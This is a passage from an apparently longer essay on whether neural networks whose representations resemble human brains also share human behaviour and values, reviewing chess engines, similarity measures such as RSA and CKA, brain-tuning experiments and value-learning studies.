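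Current engines show that such different systems can be almost equally strong. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates engines at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings much less useful. Stockfish 18 had 4093 points, with a margin of error of 9, and a recent Leela, running its large network on a graphics card, had 4080, with a margin of 21. The two engines still search differently, but they are no longer entirely independent, because Stockfish has learned much of how it evaluates positions from Leela. Stockfish 14's developers trained its network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and for version 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions.

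Different structures can produce the same behaviour (multiple realisation), so similar behaviour doesn't imply similar structure. This isn't a direct objection to Millidge, who argues from similar structure to similar behaviour. But his argument depends on systems being brain-like. If developers can reach the same ability with less brain-like systems, the argument won't apply to those systems, even if it was sound when he made it.

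### What AlphaZero learned without people

AlphaZero is an unusually good test of whether hard tasks force systems towards the same concepts. It was trained without human games, so any human concept in it must have come from the rules, its design, or playing against itself.

McGrath and colleagues looked for such ideas in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They took concepts that people use, such as whether a king is safe or a piece is under threat, and calculated the value of each concept in a large set of positions, using parts of Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation for many of them. Then they applied linear prediction to the activity in AlphaZero's network, predicting the value of a chess concept instead of the response of a voxel. They repeated this for many layers and many stages of training, which showed where in the network and when in training each concept appeared.

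AlphaZero's network came to represent many human chess concepts as it trained, and its relative values for the pieces settled close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games from successive stages of training. He thought the network had first learned what the pieces were worth, and only later learned to judge when an attack on the king was likely to work.

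Some of these concepts are better evidence of learning than others. AlphaZero's input lists where every piece stands, so even an untrained network has the information needed to count them. Learning that a rook is worth more than a bishop is better evidence, because that depends on what happens in the rest of the game. A successful formula also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. But the results support a modest version of the contravariance principle. People who play enough chess find it useful to know whether a king is safe, and AlphaZero came to represent king safety without learning from human examples.

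In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines AlphaZero preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it. To test whether the idea was new to people, they also required the pattern to fit activity from AlphaZero's own games better than activity from human games.

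Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. The group was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of the ideas previously found only in AlphaZero.

Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, argues that systems far beyond human ability may need representations quite unlike ours. His main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, won a game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that its own network gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human. But an unexpected move doesn't require an alien representation. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on human games, so it could predict what people would do and still choose something else. The grandmasters' improvement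 is another reason to doubt that better play always lies outside human concepts, though the researchers had selected ideas that were easy to teach. We don't know how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would have failed their test for teachability.

### When the rules set the goal

Two people who understand a situation equally well may want different things from it. Chess removes almost all of this variation by scoring a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0 for every player. In the simple model of a decision-maker used earlier, the rules fix U, the part that scores outcomes, and players differ in how well they predict and choose. Stockfish and Leela pursue the same result despite their different structures because their developers gave them the same goal, not because they converged on it.

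AlphaZero's concepts have the same limitation as evidence. They show that a network can develop human ideas about chess without human examples, but these ideas are all about how to win. A sense of fair play would be much more surprising, because nothing in AlphaZero's training would have rewarded one.

The difference between Maia and Leela is closer to a difference in aims. Leela chooses moves that promote winning, while Maia chooses the move that people at a certain level would most likely play, even if it throws away a winning position. Both have the same kind of network, so this difference comes mainly from training and from how each engine chooses its moves. The example is limited, because playing to win and playing the likely human move are both much simpler than anything we'd ordinarily call a value. But it counts against the idea that this architecture leads to one aim rather than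 another.

Allie's results should also make us careful about measuring values by agreement. Two versions of Allie matched people's moves at almost the same rate, yet one was far stronger against experts. Similarly, an AI system could agree with a decent person about nearly every everyday choice and differ only when the stakes are high, and an average over thousands of ordinary cases would barely show the difference.

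Resigning is the one form of human manners that appears in the game records. Players who are clearly losing often resign rather than make their opponent finish the game, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a sign of respect. Allie learned to resign too, because human games often end that way. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned and in only 0.1% of those where the person had played on. A person who resigns out of respect might also let an opponent take back an accidental move, or help a beginner understand what went wrong. Allie's training data contain only moves, thinking times and results, so we have no reason to expect it to show other kinds of courtesy.

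## Why the same representation can go with opposite choices

Maia and Leela have the same kind of network but choose moves for different ends. Comparing the networks' representations might reveal such a difference, since training shapes those too, but it could also miss it. A system's choice also depends on its readout, which RSA, linear prediction and similar measures ignore. Even an example with only two numbers per option shows how much the readout matters.

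### Three remarks and two systems

Suppose someone has just failed a driving test, and a system has to choose what to say to them from three remarks. It represents each remark by two numbers, how much it would comfort the person and how much it would hurt them. Remark A only comforts (1, 0), remark B only hurts (0, 1), and remark C is a joke that does both (1, 1).

The readout multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. In a friendly system the weights are (1, −1), so a remark's score is its comfort minus its hurt. A scores 1, B scores −1 and C scores 0, and the system picks A. A spiteful system has the same representations, but its weights are (−1, 1). A scores −1, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so the system picks B.

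These two systems rank the remarks in opposite orders, but every measure that uses only the representations rates them as identical. They have the same table of dissimilarities, a linear formula converts one system's activity into the other's without error, and their individual units correspond one to one.

The reverse can happen too. If we multiply the friendly system's comfort number by 3, the representations become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). If we also divide the comfort weight by 3, the readout becomes (1/3, −1) and the scores are again 1, −1 and 0. The stretched system makes the same choice as before, but the straight-line distances between its representations have changed:

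| System | A to B | A to C | B to C | Scores of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 | A |
| Spiteful | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1, 0 | B |
| Friendly, stretched | 3.16 | 1 | 3 | 1, −1, 0 | A |

With these distances, the RSA score is 1 for the friendly and spiteful systems, which disagree, and only 0.56 for the two friendly systems, which always agree. Linear prediction without the ridge penalty would undo the stretch, so it would correctly treat the two friendly systems as alike. But it would also give the spiteful system a perfect score.

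### The same freedom in larger networks

A network with two layers of weights and no non-linear functions computes

y = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ is the table of weights that produces the representation h = W₁x, and W₂ is the readout. Let Q be any invertible table of weights, which means that another table, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. We can then insert both between the layers:

y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

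The output is the same for every input, but the representation is Qh instead of h. In the example, Q multiplied the comfort number by 3 and Q⁻¹ divided the comfort weight by 3. We can also keep W₁ and replace W₂ with −W₂, which changes the sign of every output without changing the representation.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every combination of weights that lets such a network solve a given task. For a task that involved linking items to their places in a hierarchy, they found a solution in which the items' representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers, but its table of similarities no longer reflected the hierarchy.

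Braun and colleagues also simulated networks that moved at random among solutions to the same task. For the most flexible solutions, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably while the outputs stayed the same. Linear prediction scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks did the same task. Brains may change in a similar way. Studies in several species have found that the activity a stimulus evokes can drift over time, and Braun and colleagues point out that this drift need not change what the animal perceives or does.

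Much of this freedom remains in networks with non-linear functions. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. Braun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activity for 1,024 pictures into an image of two elephants, and the network still classified every training picture as before. They had to engineer this result, so it shows what is possible rather than what training usually produces.

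Language models have some of this freedom too. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies a class of networks that includes them. Under certain conditions, if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear transformation must convert one's representations into the other's. This need not hold if the probabilities are only nearly the same, and the paper constructs two networks with very similar outputs and very different representations.

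### When similar behaviour does go with similar representations

In practice, networks that learn the same task often develop similar representations. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains one way this can happen. It studies linear networks trained on facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. The formula for what the networks learned contains an arbitrary invertible matrix Q, as above. But if training starts from small random weights, Q is close to a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged, so two such networks end up with almost the same table of similarities even though their individual units respond differently. Networks that started from large weights learned the same facts but had different tables.

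Small starting weights help because they lead to something close to a least-effort solution, the one with the smallest weights that solve the task. For exact least-effort solutions, Saxe and colleagues proved that

S_behaviour = (S_representation)²

In the equation S_behaviour = S_representation², S_representation is a table of how similar the network's internal patterns are for each pair of items, S_behaviour is the same table for its outputs, and squaring means multiplying the table by itself as a matrix. The outputs therefore follow the same distinctions as the representations but separate major categories, such as animals and plants, more sharply. Saxe and colleagues speculate that the tables for human and monkey visual cortex are similar because both brains have found nearly least-effort solutions to similar tasks.

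Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would push a network towards economical solutions like these. Good performance on new data doesn't do it, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when the representations are large, and errors in the earlier weights do more damage when the readout weights are large. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected extra error grows with

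(sum of squared representations) + (sum of squared readout weights)

This total is (1 + 1 + 2) + 2 = 6 for the friendly system and (9 + 1 + 10) + 1.1, or about 21, for the stretched version, so unreliable connections would disrupt the stretched version much more. Since synapses do fluctuate, brains may have a reason to avoid such solutions. The spiteful system's total is also 6, so pressure to keep the total low makes representations more predictable without favouring friendly systems over spiteful ones.

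Saxe and colleagues' equation can't distinguish the friendly system from the spiteful one either. S_behaviour describes which items get similar outputs, and changing the sign of every output leaves it unchanged. Both systems treat A and B as opposites, so S_behaviour is the same for both. The result explains why networks that learn the same answers may come to resemble each other, but we can't use it to infer from a resemblance that two networks learned the same answers.

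### Which measures track behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity measures on many trained networks, checking whether larger differences between representations went with larger differences in performance. In one test, they deleted dimensions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that varied least. They compared the result with the original using CKA, a close relative of RSA. They had to delete 97% of the dimensions before CKA showed a larger difference than it found between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that used the representation to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

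The most consistent measure was an older one, Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit another as closely as possible. Even this often failed to predict how networks would perform on unfamiliar material. Ding and colleagues examined 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that performed similarly on ordinary examples but scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of tricky sentences. The measures predicted these differences moderately well, with rank correlations of about 0.5. But the best correlation was only 0.12 for networks that also differed in their pretraining, on a test involving numbers, and 0.06 for vision networks tested on corrupted pictures. This is discouraging for predicting values from representations, because the situations that matter most may be ones nobody has tested.

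*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision networks on 17 sets of pictures. The researchers trained a linear readout on each network to name the objects, then measured how far the networks agreed, including on their mistakes. Procrustes similarity tracked this agreement best, with a correlation of 0.70, followed by CKA at 0.64 and RSA at 0.52. Linear prediction, the usual basis for brain scores, had a correlation of only 0.26. It is so flexible that it could predict the activity of untrained networks well from that of trained ones.

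A correlation of 0.70 is substantial, and it is evidence that representations carry some information about behaviour. But Bo and colleagues trained every readout towards the same goal, which was to give the correct labels. If they had trained half of the readouts to give wrong names, agreement between the systems would have fallen sharply, while every representational score would have stayed the same. They acknowledge that other kinds of readout might reveal different relationships between the networks.

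In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved that CKA and some related measures equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts for two systems, taken over many possible tasks. For each task, both readouts have the same target. A high score therefore means that the two systems would tend to give similar answers if someone trained their readouts on the same task.

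*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This is compatible with the example of the remarks, because the paper calls two representations functionally similar if they contain the same information about a task, so that ideal readouts for that task would do equally well on either. The friendly and spiteful systems meet this definition, because a developer could attach a friendly readout to the spiteful system's representations. The theorem concerns what the systems could do, so they may still do opposite things.

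### Comparing what drives the choice

Another approach is to compare only the part of each representation that matters for a decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei did this for monkeys and vision networks in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two. A picture's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or chair-like the picture is to that system. They then calculated how closely two systems' decision variables agreed across the pictures within each category, and corrected for noise. This agreement can be low even when both systems classify every picture correctly, because they may disagree about which chairs look most like cars.

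The recordings came from two monkeys that saw 3,200 pictures. The monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, but the average correlation between a monkey and one of 43 standard networks was only 0.29. Networks that were better at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tended to match the monkeys less well. Training on larger collections did not improve the match, and neither did training networks to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them. The networks trained to resist these changes had a correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the monkeys.

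The downward trend also appeared with a third monkey from another dataset. Three monkeys is still a very small sample, and the public dataset that Qian and colleagues used for the first two covers only 100 neurons per monkey. A more basic limitation is that the monkeys only looked at the pictures and made no choices. The researchers calculated the readout that would *best* separate the categories, and the monkeys' brains may not use it.

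Choosing a different readout can change the results considerably. Earlier behavioural studies found that vision networks agreed with one another far more than people did. Qian and colleagues reanalysed some of those data and traced much of this agreement to the way the earlier researchers had converted network outputs into answers, which biased many networks towards the same categories. With a trained readout, the networks agreed much less.

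For the three remarks, decision variable correlation distinguishes the friendly systems from the spiteful one if we use the scores that each system acts on. The correlation is 1 between the two friendly systems and −1 between either of them and the spiteful one. But if we trained a readout on each system to pick out comforting remarks, as Qian and colleagues trained theirs to separate categories, the friendly and spiteful systems would again appear identical. To find out a system's preferences, we need the readout it uses to choose, or choices from which we can infer that readout. An earlier version of the method, which Geisler helped to develop, infers decision variables from choices.

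### Representing a value and acting on it

A system represents a value if its activity contains the information needed to tell which outcomes would serve that value. It acts on the value if its choices tend to bring about those outcomes. The friendly and spiteful systems both represent kindness, but only the friendly one acts on it. The spiteful system needs the representation too, because it would often comfort people by accident if it couldn't tell comfort from hurt.

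Human-like representations still limit what a system can value. No readout can distinguish two options that have the same representation. Neither number in the example concerns truth, so the system could not prefer an honest comforting remark to a comforting lie. A linear readout must also give C, the mixture of A and B, the sum of their scores, so it could not score A and B positively but C negatively. If a language model represents honesty and fairness much as people do, its developers can at least train it to base its choices on them.

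Representations can also make some values easier to learn. Stretching the comfort number by 3 makes the same training error change the comfort weight three times as much, and each change in the weight then affects the score three times as much. One training step on remark A therefore moves its score nine times as far. So a system that prominently represents what people care about might learn to care about it sooner. This fits the earlier experiment in which agents with human-like representations learned people's judgements more easily. But reversing the signs of any linear readout's weights reverses the whole ranking without changing the weights' sizes, so a representation that makes one set of values easy to learn makes the opposite set equally easy to learn.

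This adds to Millidge's doubt about whether reinforcement learning would attach to the right concepts. In his account of the brain, the basal ganglia perform much of the readout, so even a model with a perfect brain score for the cortex might not pursue what a person pursues. Further training can also reverse a real network's values while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

Real networks may have no sharp boundary between representation and readout, because a preference must appear as activity somewhere, perhaps in the later layers. If we knew which units carried a system's scores, we could look at them. But the usual similarity measures would still miss a reversed preference. Suppose one system scores three options (1, −1, 0) and another scores them (−1, 1, 0). The distances between options are the same in both, so RSA treats the scores as the same, and linear prediction converts one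 set into the other with a coefficient of −1. Besides comparing activity, we therefore need to know how it affects what each system does.

We can investigate this by removing parts of the network. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* notes that the information available in a representation may have little to do with the information later layers use, and tests similarity measures by removing groups of units and observing how performance changes. If we removed the hurt number from the friendly system, remarks A and C would both score 1, so the system would no longer prefer plain comfort to the joke that stings. In the spiteful system, A and C would both score −1 and B would score 0, so it would still choose B, the hurtful remark, but only because B comforts no one.

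## Experiments that change a network's resemblance to people and watch its behaviour

The friendly and spiteful systems show that two networks can share a representation and still make opposite choices, but not how often this happens in networks that people actually train. Much of the evidence on how often it happens comes from comparing networks that have already been trained. Researchers give each network a brain score and check whether those with higher scores behave more like people. Even if they do, neither similarity need cause the other. Larger models might have higher brain scores for one reason and behave more like people for another, so the two would rise together in any collection of large and small models.

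An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing the resemblance. If researchers raise a model's brain score without making the model larger, and it then behaves more like a person, size can't be the explanation. But the score depends on the model's weights, so any training that changes it will probably change other things too. A good experiment therefore needs a control, a second model that goes through the same training except for the part meant to change the resemblance.

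### Instruction-tuning and reading times

Instruction-tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. People tend to prefer the answers of a model trained this way. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training also makes a model's representations more like a brain's. They compared 8 ordinary language models with 17 instruction-tuned ones, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion weights, on three sets of fMRI recordings of people reading or listening.

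Instruction-tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average, and the average rose on all three datasets. These are relative gains, and in absolute terms they are small. For two sizes of a model called LLaMA, the correlations between predicted and actual brain responses were:

| Size | Before instruction-tuning | After instruction-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| 33 billion weights | 0.227 | 0.232 |

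The smaller model scored slightly higher after tuning than the larger one did before it, so size can't account for the whole difference. Some of the gain came from training on more text. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on instructions and answers, then repeated the training without the instructions. The brain score rose both times, but it rose more with the instructions.

To compare behaviour, Aw and colleagues used the reading times of 179 people who had read ten stories at their own pace, one word at a time. Readers slow down at words they find difficult or unexpected, and a language model's loss is higher on words it predicted poorly. The behavioural match is the correlation between reading time and loss across all the words.

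Instruction-tuning made the models' representations slightly more brain-like and their answers more popular, but it generally didn't improve this match with how people read a story. In half of the models, the match stayed the same or got worse. Perhaps we shouldn't expect an improvement, because instruction-tuning teaches a model to answer requests, which has little to do with a reader's hesitation over an odd word.

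Aw and colleagues acknowledge that reading time is only one kind of behaviour. Instruction-tuning might well have improved the match on others, such as which jokes a model rates as funny or which arguments change its answers. The team in Los Angeles later reanalysed two of the three sets of recordings. Some of the larger models also scored above the estimated noise ceiling, which suggests that the ceiling was too low. Reading times have no bearing on values, since a kind person and a cruel one may slow down at the same words.

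### Following a model through training

Across the models that Aw and colleagues tested, brain scores had a correlation of 0.95 with size (on a logarithmic scale) and 0.81 with performance on a test of world knowledge. Neither size nor knowledge predicted how well a model matched human reading times. Three of the same researchers then worked on *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which followed eight Pythia models from the start of training to the end. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the researchers tested 34 of the checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each size.

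They took two precautions that earlier work often lacked. First, they used some stories or topics to fit the formula for predicting brain activity, and tested it on entirely different ones. Second, they used only 128 units from each model, so that larger models didn't get an advantage just by supplying more numbers. They chose units that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words.

Even before training, the models had about half the brain score of trained ones, mainly because attention lets a transformer combine information from several words. The score hardly changed over the first 128 million training tokens. It then climbed steeply and peaked at about 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through the full 300 billion. For the rest of training it stayed level or fell slightly.

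Performance on grammar followed a similar course, levelling off at around 4 billion tokens. The researchers tested it with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Scores on tests of world knowledge, reasoning and social common sense kept improving long after the brain score had stopped. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly encodes the form of language, and that we should look elsewhere in the brain for resemblances in reasoning or social understanding.

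This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations in the earlier study. Once the researchers took the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted brain score. The earlier correlation with size may therefore be partly due to the extra inputs that large models provide to the regression. Large models also know more, which could explain why world knowledge seemed to matter so much.

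The brain score and the match to reading times rose together until the models had trained on about 2 billion tokens. After that the correlation faded, and in the larger models it became negative. The likely reason is that the models had become better than people at predicting text, so their predictions were a worse guide to which words slow readers down. For example, a reader who only half remembers an old legal phrase may slow down at every word, while a model trained on a thousand copies of the phrase gives each word a high probability.

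AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't intervene on the brain score, so their results can't show that learning grammar caused it to rise. Training changed the models' grammar and their brain scores at around the same time, along with much else. The study does establish that a link between brain score and behaviour can hold in weak models and disappear in stronger ones. Current models are far more capable than the Pythia models, so links found in early language models may not hold for them.

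### Training a model to predict the brain badly

If resemblance to the brain helps a model with language, removing that resemblance should make the model worse at language. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by trying to make BERT, a small GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B bad at predicting brain activity while keeping them good at predicting words.

Each model had its usual output, which predicts words, and a new one, which predicted fMRI responses from the model's activity with a linear formula. The new output learned to predict the scans as well as it could. Normally, backpropagation would also adjust the rest of the model to make those predictions easier. Merlin and Toneva inserted a step called gradient reversal, which changes the sign of the brain-prediction signal before it reaches the rest of the model. The model then learns to make the predictions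 harder. If θ stands for the model's weights, each training step is

θ becomes θ − η(0.1 · ∂L_words/∂θ − 10 · ∂L_brain/∂θ)

where L_words is the loss for predicting words and L_brain is the loss for predicting the scans. The minus sign in front of the second term is the reversal. The numbers 0.1 and 10 set how much each loss counts. L_brain is minus the *squared* correlation between predicted and actual responses, because a strong negative correlation would reveal as much about the scans as a strong positive one.

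It works a bit like a poker player practising against someone who is learning to read their face. As the opponent gets better at spotting signs, the player gets better at hiding them while still trying to play well.

The scans came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* word by word and six who read 11 stories. For the control, Merlin and Toneva repeated the procedure, including gradient reversal, but shuffled the order of the scans so that they no longer matched the words. Any damage from the extra training, or from the conflict between the two losses, should appear in the control too. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the one trained on real scans had a significantly lower brain score. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* chapter, the pairs for six of the eight readers met these conditions.

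They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to detect a linguistic property from the model's representations. One classifier, for example, had to classify "the cucumber were hurled into the air" as ungrammatical. A model won on a dataset only if it beat its partner by a statistically significant margin over repeated runs. Averaged over all combinations of model and recordings, the brain-misaligned models won significantly less often than the controls.

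The result was clear for BERT and Llama with both sets of scans, but weaker for GPT-2. With the *Harry Potter* scans, GPT-2's difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055, where the usual threshold is 0.05). With the stories, its results were inconsistent, and the training had significantly reduced the brain score for only three of the six readers. So the training that reduced the brain score least also had the least reliable effect on language. All three models are small, and the newest dates from 2024, so the effect could be quite different in the much larger models of 2026.

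Merlin and Toneva take their results as evidence that a model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language, but gradient reversal could produce the same results by removing linguistic information directly. The people in the scanner were reading, so their brain activity depended partly on what the words meant and how the sentences fitted together. Gradient reversal removes whatever in the model's activity predicts the scans, which must include some of this information. The control model was trained with shuffled scans, which had no relation to the text, so its training did not target this information. We would then expect classifiers to find less linguistic information in the brain-misaligned model, even if resembling a brain doesn't itself matter. The benchmark also tests whether a classifier can recover a sentence's length, one of the simple features that can raise a brain score.

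A different control could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could use gradient reversal to remove linguistic information that doesn't come from a brain, such as static word embeddings, until the classifiers had lost about the same amount of information on some of the tests. If the brain-misaligned models still did worse on the other tests, the scans would seem to contain something that language models especially need. Testing word prediction on other kinds of text would also help. Merlin and Toneva tested it on held-out parts of the same chapter and stories they used for training, so a model could have passed while becoming worse at predicting other text.

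Either way, the experiment measures capability. The classifiers test whether a model's representations contain the right answer, not whether the model makes the same mistakes as people. Nobody tested whether the brain-misaligned models had become less honest or helpful.

### Training a model to predict the brain well

Merlin and Toneva also trained models in the opposite direction by leaving out the gradient reversal, a method called brain-tuning. The brain-tuned models did significantly better on the linguistic tests than the controls with shuffled scans, in every combination of model and recordings.

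That comparison favours brain-tuning, because the controls had gone through gradient reversal and the brain-tuned models hadn't. The brain-tuned models significantly outperformed the original pretrained models in four of the six combinations, though the original models were still stronger in some settings. But the original models hadn't had the additional training on text. The fairest control would be a model trained to predict shuffled scans without gradient reversal.

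Brain-tuning seems to teach models something general. According to The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, models tuned on brain recordings of people listening to speech can predict brain activity in new people hearing new stories, and become better at processing speech generally. If tuning had only taught them the quirks of a few people's scans, it wouldn't carry over like this.

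*Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a brain-tuning project that came closer to the subject of values. It used fMRI recordings of people judging short scenarios in which someone did harm or broke a taboo, sometimes by accident. The researchers fine-tuned four BERT-style models to predict these scans. They also trained the models on part of ETHICS, a large set of examples that people have labelled as morally acceptable or not. They hoped that adding the scans would improve the models' answers more than training on ETHICS alone.

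The 450 fine-tuning runs produced no consistent improvement. One model gained 2.5% on one test, but this was within the margin of error. More importantly, the models' brain scores didn't rise either, so the training had failed to make them more brain-like and we can't tell what would have happened if it had succeeded. The researchers call the project inconclusive and say it isn't strong evidence against using brain data in this way.

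Even a success would not have settled whether the model shared human values. A model does well on ETHICS by labelling conduct as people would, and a con artist could do that too without being guided by those labels.

### Fitting a vision network to monkey neurons

Vision networks have a weakness that people don't seem to share. Adding noise too faint for a person to see can make a network that had recognised a chihuahua in a photograph classify it as a microwave with high confidence. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and a network that resists such changes is called adversarially robust.

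Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, tested whether making a network's representations more brain-like would also make its behaviour more human-like. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques, then fine-tuned vision networks to make their late representations more like the monkeys', while keeping the networks accurate at recognising objects. By varying the training settings, they produced networks that differed in their similarity to IT. They measured this similarity on monkeys whose recordings they hadn't used for training.

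Networks that resembled IT more closely also behaved more like people and were more adversarially robust. This is the best evidence here that making a network more brain-like can make it behave more as people do. It was also a favourable case, because earlier research had shown that activity in IT predicts very accurately how primates recognise objects. Dapello and colleagues were therefore copying a part of the brain closely linked to the behaviour they were testing. Aw and colleagues measured brain activity while people read, and that activity may be much less closely related to how long someone pauses on a word.

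The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to categories of object that weren't used to fit the networks to IT. The MIT News headline *When computer vision works more like a brain, it sees more like people do* seems to be true only of the kinds of things that the training covered. If brain data about values had the same limitation, a network fitted to people's responses to theft might be no more human in its response to blackmail. Later work such as *Monkey upload* has tried fitting networks to more than one stage of the macaque visual system, in the hope of transferring more of what makes it robust.

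Making a network robust doesn't seem, in turn, to make it more like monkeys or people. Developers can make a network robust without brain data by adding adversarial examples to its training. The networks Qian and colleagues tested that had been trained this way were no closer to the monkeys than before, though they had become much less similar to ordinary networks. Qian and colleagues also cite studies in which robust networks still made different errors from people's, and the title of a more recent paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), makes the same point.

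A closer match to people's behaviour doesn't require a closer match to the brain either. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained and tested more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions, varying their size and the amount of data. As the models grew, their similarity to the brain levelled off, but their match to behaviour kept improving. With reading times, by contrast, more training eventually made models less like people. How scale affects a behavioural match seems to depend heavily on which behaviour we measure.

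Researchers can also fit networks to people's judgements instead of their neural activity. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) adjusted vision networks to agree with people about which pictures are similar. A simple version of this made the networks more human-like but less capable, because it disturbed the fine distinctions they had already learned. Another version changed the overall arrangement of the representations but preserved these distinctions, and it made the networks considerably better at learning from a few examples.

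### Learning a person's values

The earlier bandit experiment measured how human-like representations affect the learning of values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths imagine a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. Suppose it takes sweets without paying and its owner scolds it. We'd like the robot to infer that it shouldn't steal a bicycle either, without having to try it first.

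Whether the robot draws this conclusion depends on which actions it treats as similar. Suppose it gives every action a score, with zero as neutral, and the owner's reaction gives stealing sweets a score of −20. In the simplest version of the method, the robot predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the old action's score by the similarity between the two. If it rates the similarity between stealing sweets and stealing a bicycle at 0.8, it will predict a score of −16 and not steal the bicycle. A robot that goes by superficial wording might rate stealing a bicycle as only 0.1 similar to stealing sweets, and selling sweets as 0.8 similar. It would then predict −2 for stealing a bicycle and −16 for selling sweets.

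With more than one action to learn from, the formula for one type of agent is

ŷ = K\*ᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of scores the agent has learned so far, K is a table of similarities among those actions, K\* is a table of their similarities to the new actions, and ŷ is the list of predictions. The agent's representation of the world enters only through K and K\*. Wynn and her co-authors kept these tables fixed during learning, so that they could compare agents that differed only in what they treated as similar.

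They first ran a simulation with invented moral scores. They calculated a perfect similarity table from the scores, then corrupted it by replacing some scores with random ones and recalculating. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with more corrupted tables earned less reward and took more immoral actions. Beyond a certain level of corruption, agents did better by ignoring similarity altogether. This is a true intervention, but the result is not very surprising, because the researchers had built the table from the values the agents had to learn, so corrupting it removed some of the information about those values.

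For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate them from 0 to 100 and judge how similar they were to one another. They obtained similarity tables from 16 programs that turn text into lists of numbers, and from several GPT models that they asked for ratings. Each agent used one of these tables and had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions. At each step, it saw ten randomly selected actions, chose one, and received a reward close to the human rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

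Agents with more human-like tables made safer choices, meaning they chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, and did better on the unfamiliar actions. This held for most of the ten kinds of rating. The exception was ratings of how difficult an action is, where a human-like table didn't significantly help with unfamiliar actions. The researchers suspect this is because people differ too much in what they find difficult.

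In this part of the study, the researchers compared existing language models rather than altering one, so the models with the most human-like tables might simply have been better models. As a check, they also set the reward to the number of characters in each description. Human-like similarity was not the best predictor of length, and a table based on length was useless for learning human values. So human-like tables don't help with every task. They seem to help with these ratings because the ratings reflect distinctions that people make.

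The formula also shows that the experiment measures how easily an agent learns values, not which values it has. Changing the sign of every score in y reverses the predictions, as with the friendly and spiteful readouts, so an owner who approved of theft could teach the robot that value just as quickly with the same similarity table.

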